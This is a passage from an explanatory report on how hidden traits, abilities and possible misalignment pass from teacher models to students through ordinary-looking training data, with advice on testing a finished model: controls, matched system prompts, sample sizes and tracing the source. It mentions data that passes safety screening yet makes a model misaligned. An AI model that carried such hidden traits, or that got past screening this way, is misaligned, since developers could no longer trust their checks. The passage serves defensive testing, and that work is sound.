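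Researchers still disagree about how easily the effect arises in ordinary training. Nief and colleagues found it when they used LoRA, a common method that trains a small set of added parameters, but not when they trained the whole model. Tang and colleagues found it after training a whole model, but that model had only 160 million parameters.

The trait can also be an ability, and the data can be ordinary instruction examples. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a teacher that was good at counting letters answered instructions from the Alpaca collection. A student with the same base model, trained on those answers, improved by as much as 32.5 percentage points at counting letters, to 59.8%. A student from a different model family scored 9.5%, compared with 9.3% for a control student.

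SCoder's synthesizers train on their own output, where hidden traits should pass on most strongly. The code-writing model has a different base model, so it should inherit less. Choosing the responses to which the target model assigns the highest probability might increase the risk, if those responses come mostly from closely related models. Harmful traits are a greater concern than a liking for cats. In October 2026, Balcells Obeso and colleagues at Anthropic showed that training data can pass safety screening and still make a model misaligned.

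### Testing the finished model

A developer should select examples using the quality score together with checks for near-copies and for fit, and should test the finished model separately. Programming benchmarks alone are not enough for that test, because an unwanted trait can appear in answers that have nothing to do with programming.

The best comparison is with a control model trained in the same way on the same tasks, but with responses from a different author. If both models change in the same way, the tasks or the training method probably caused the change. If only one changes, the responses probably caused it.

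The test prompts also matter. In experiments by Nief and colleagues, one student learned from a teacher that favoured wolves. When tested with the same system prompt (the standing instructions at the start of a conversation) as in training, the student named wolves in about 50% of its answers. Without a system prompt, it named them in only 13%, compared with 9% before training. A developer who tested only without the training prompt could easily have missed the change.

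Rare behaviour takes many answers to find. If a model shows a trait in 2% of its answers, the chance that it appears at least once in n independent answers is 1 − 0.98ⁿ. Twenty answers would reveal it only about a third of the time, and a developer needs about 150 for a 95% chance. If a test finds the trait, the developer can trace it using a record of which model wrote each example, by retraining without one of those models' examples at a time and seeing when the trait disappears. The individual quality scores will not help with this.
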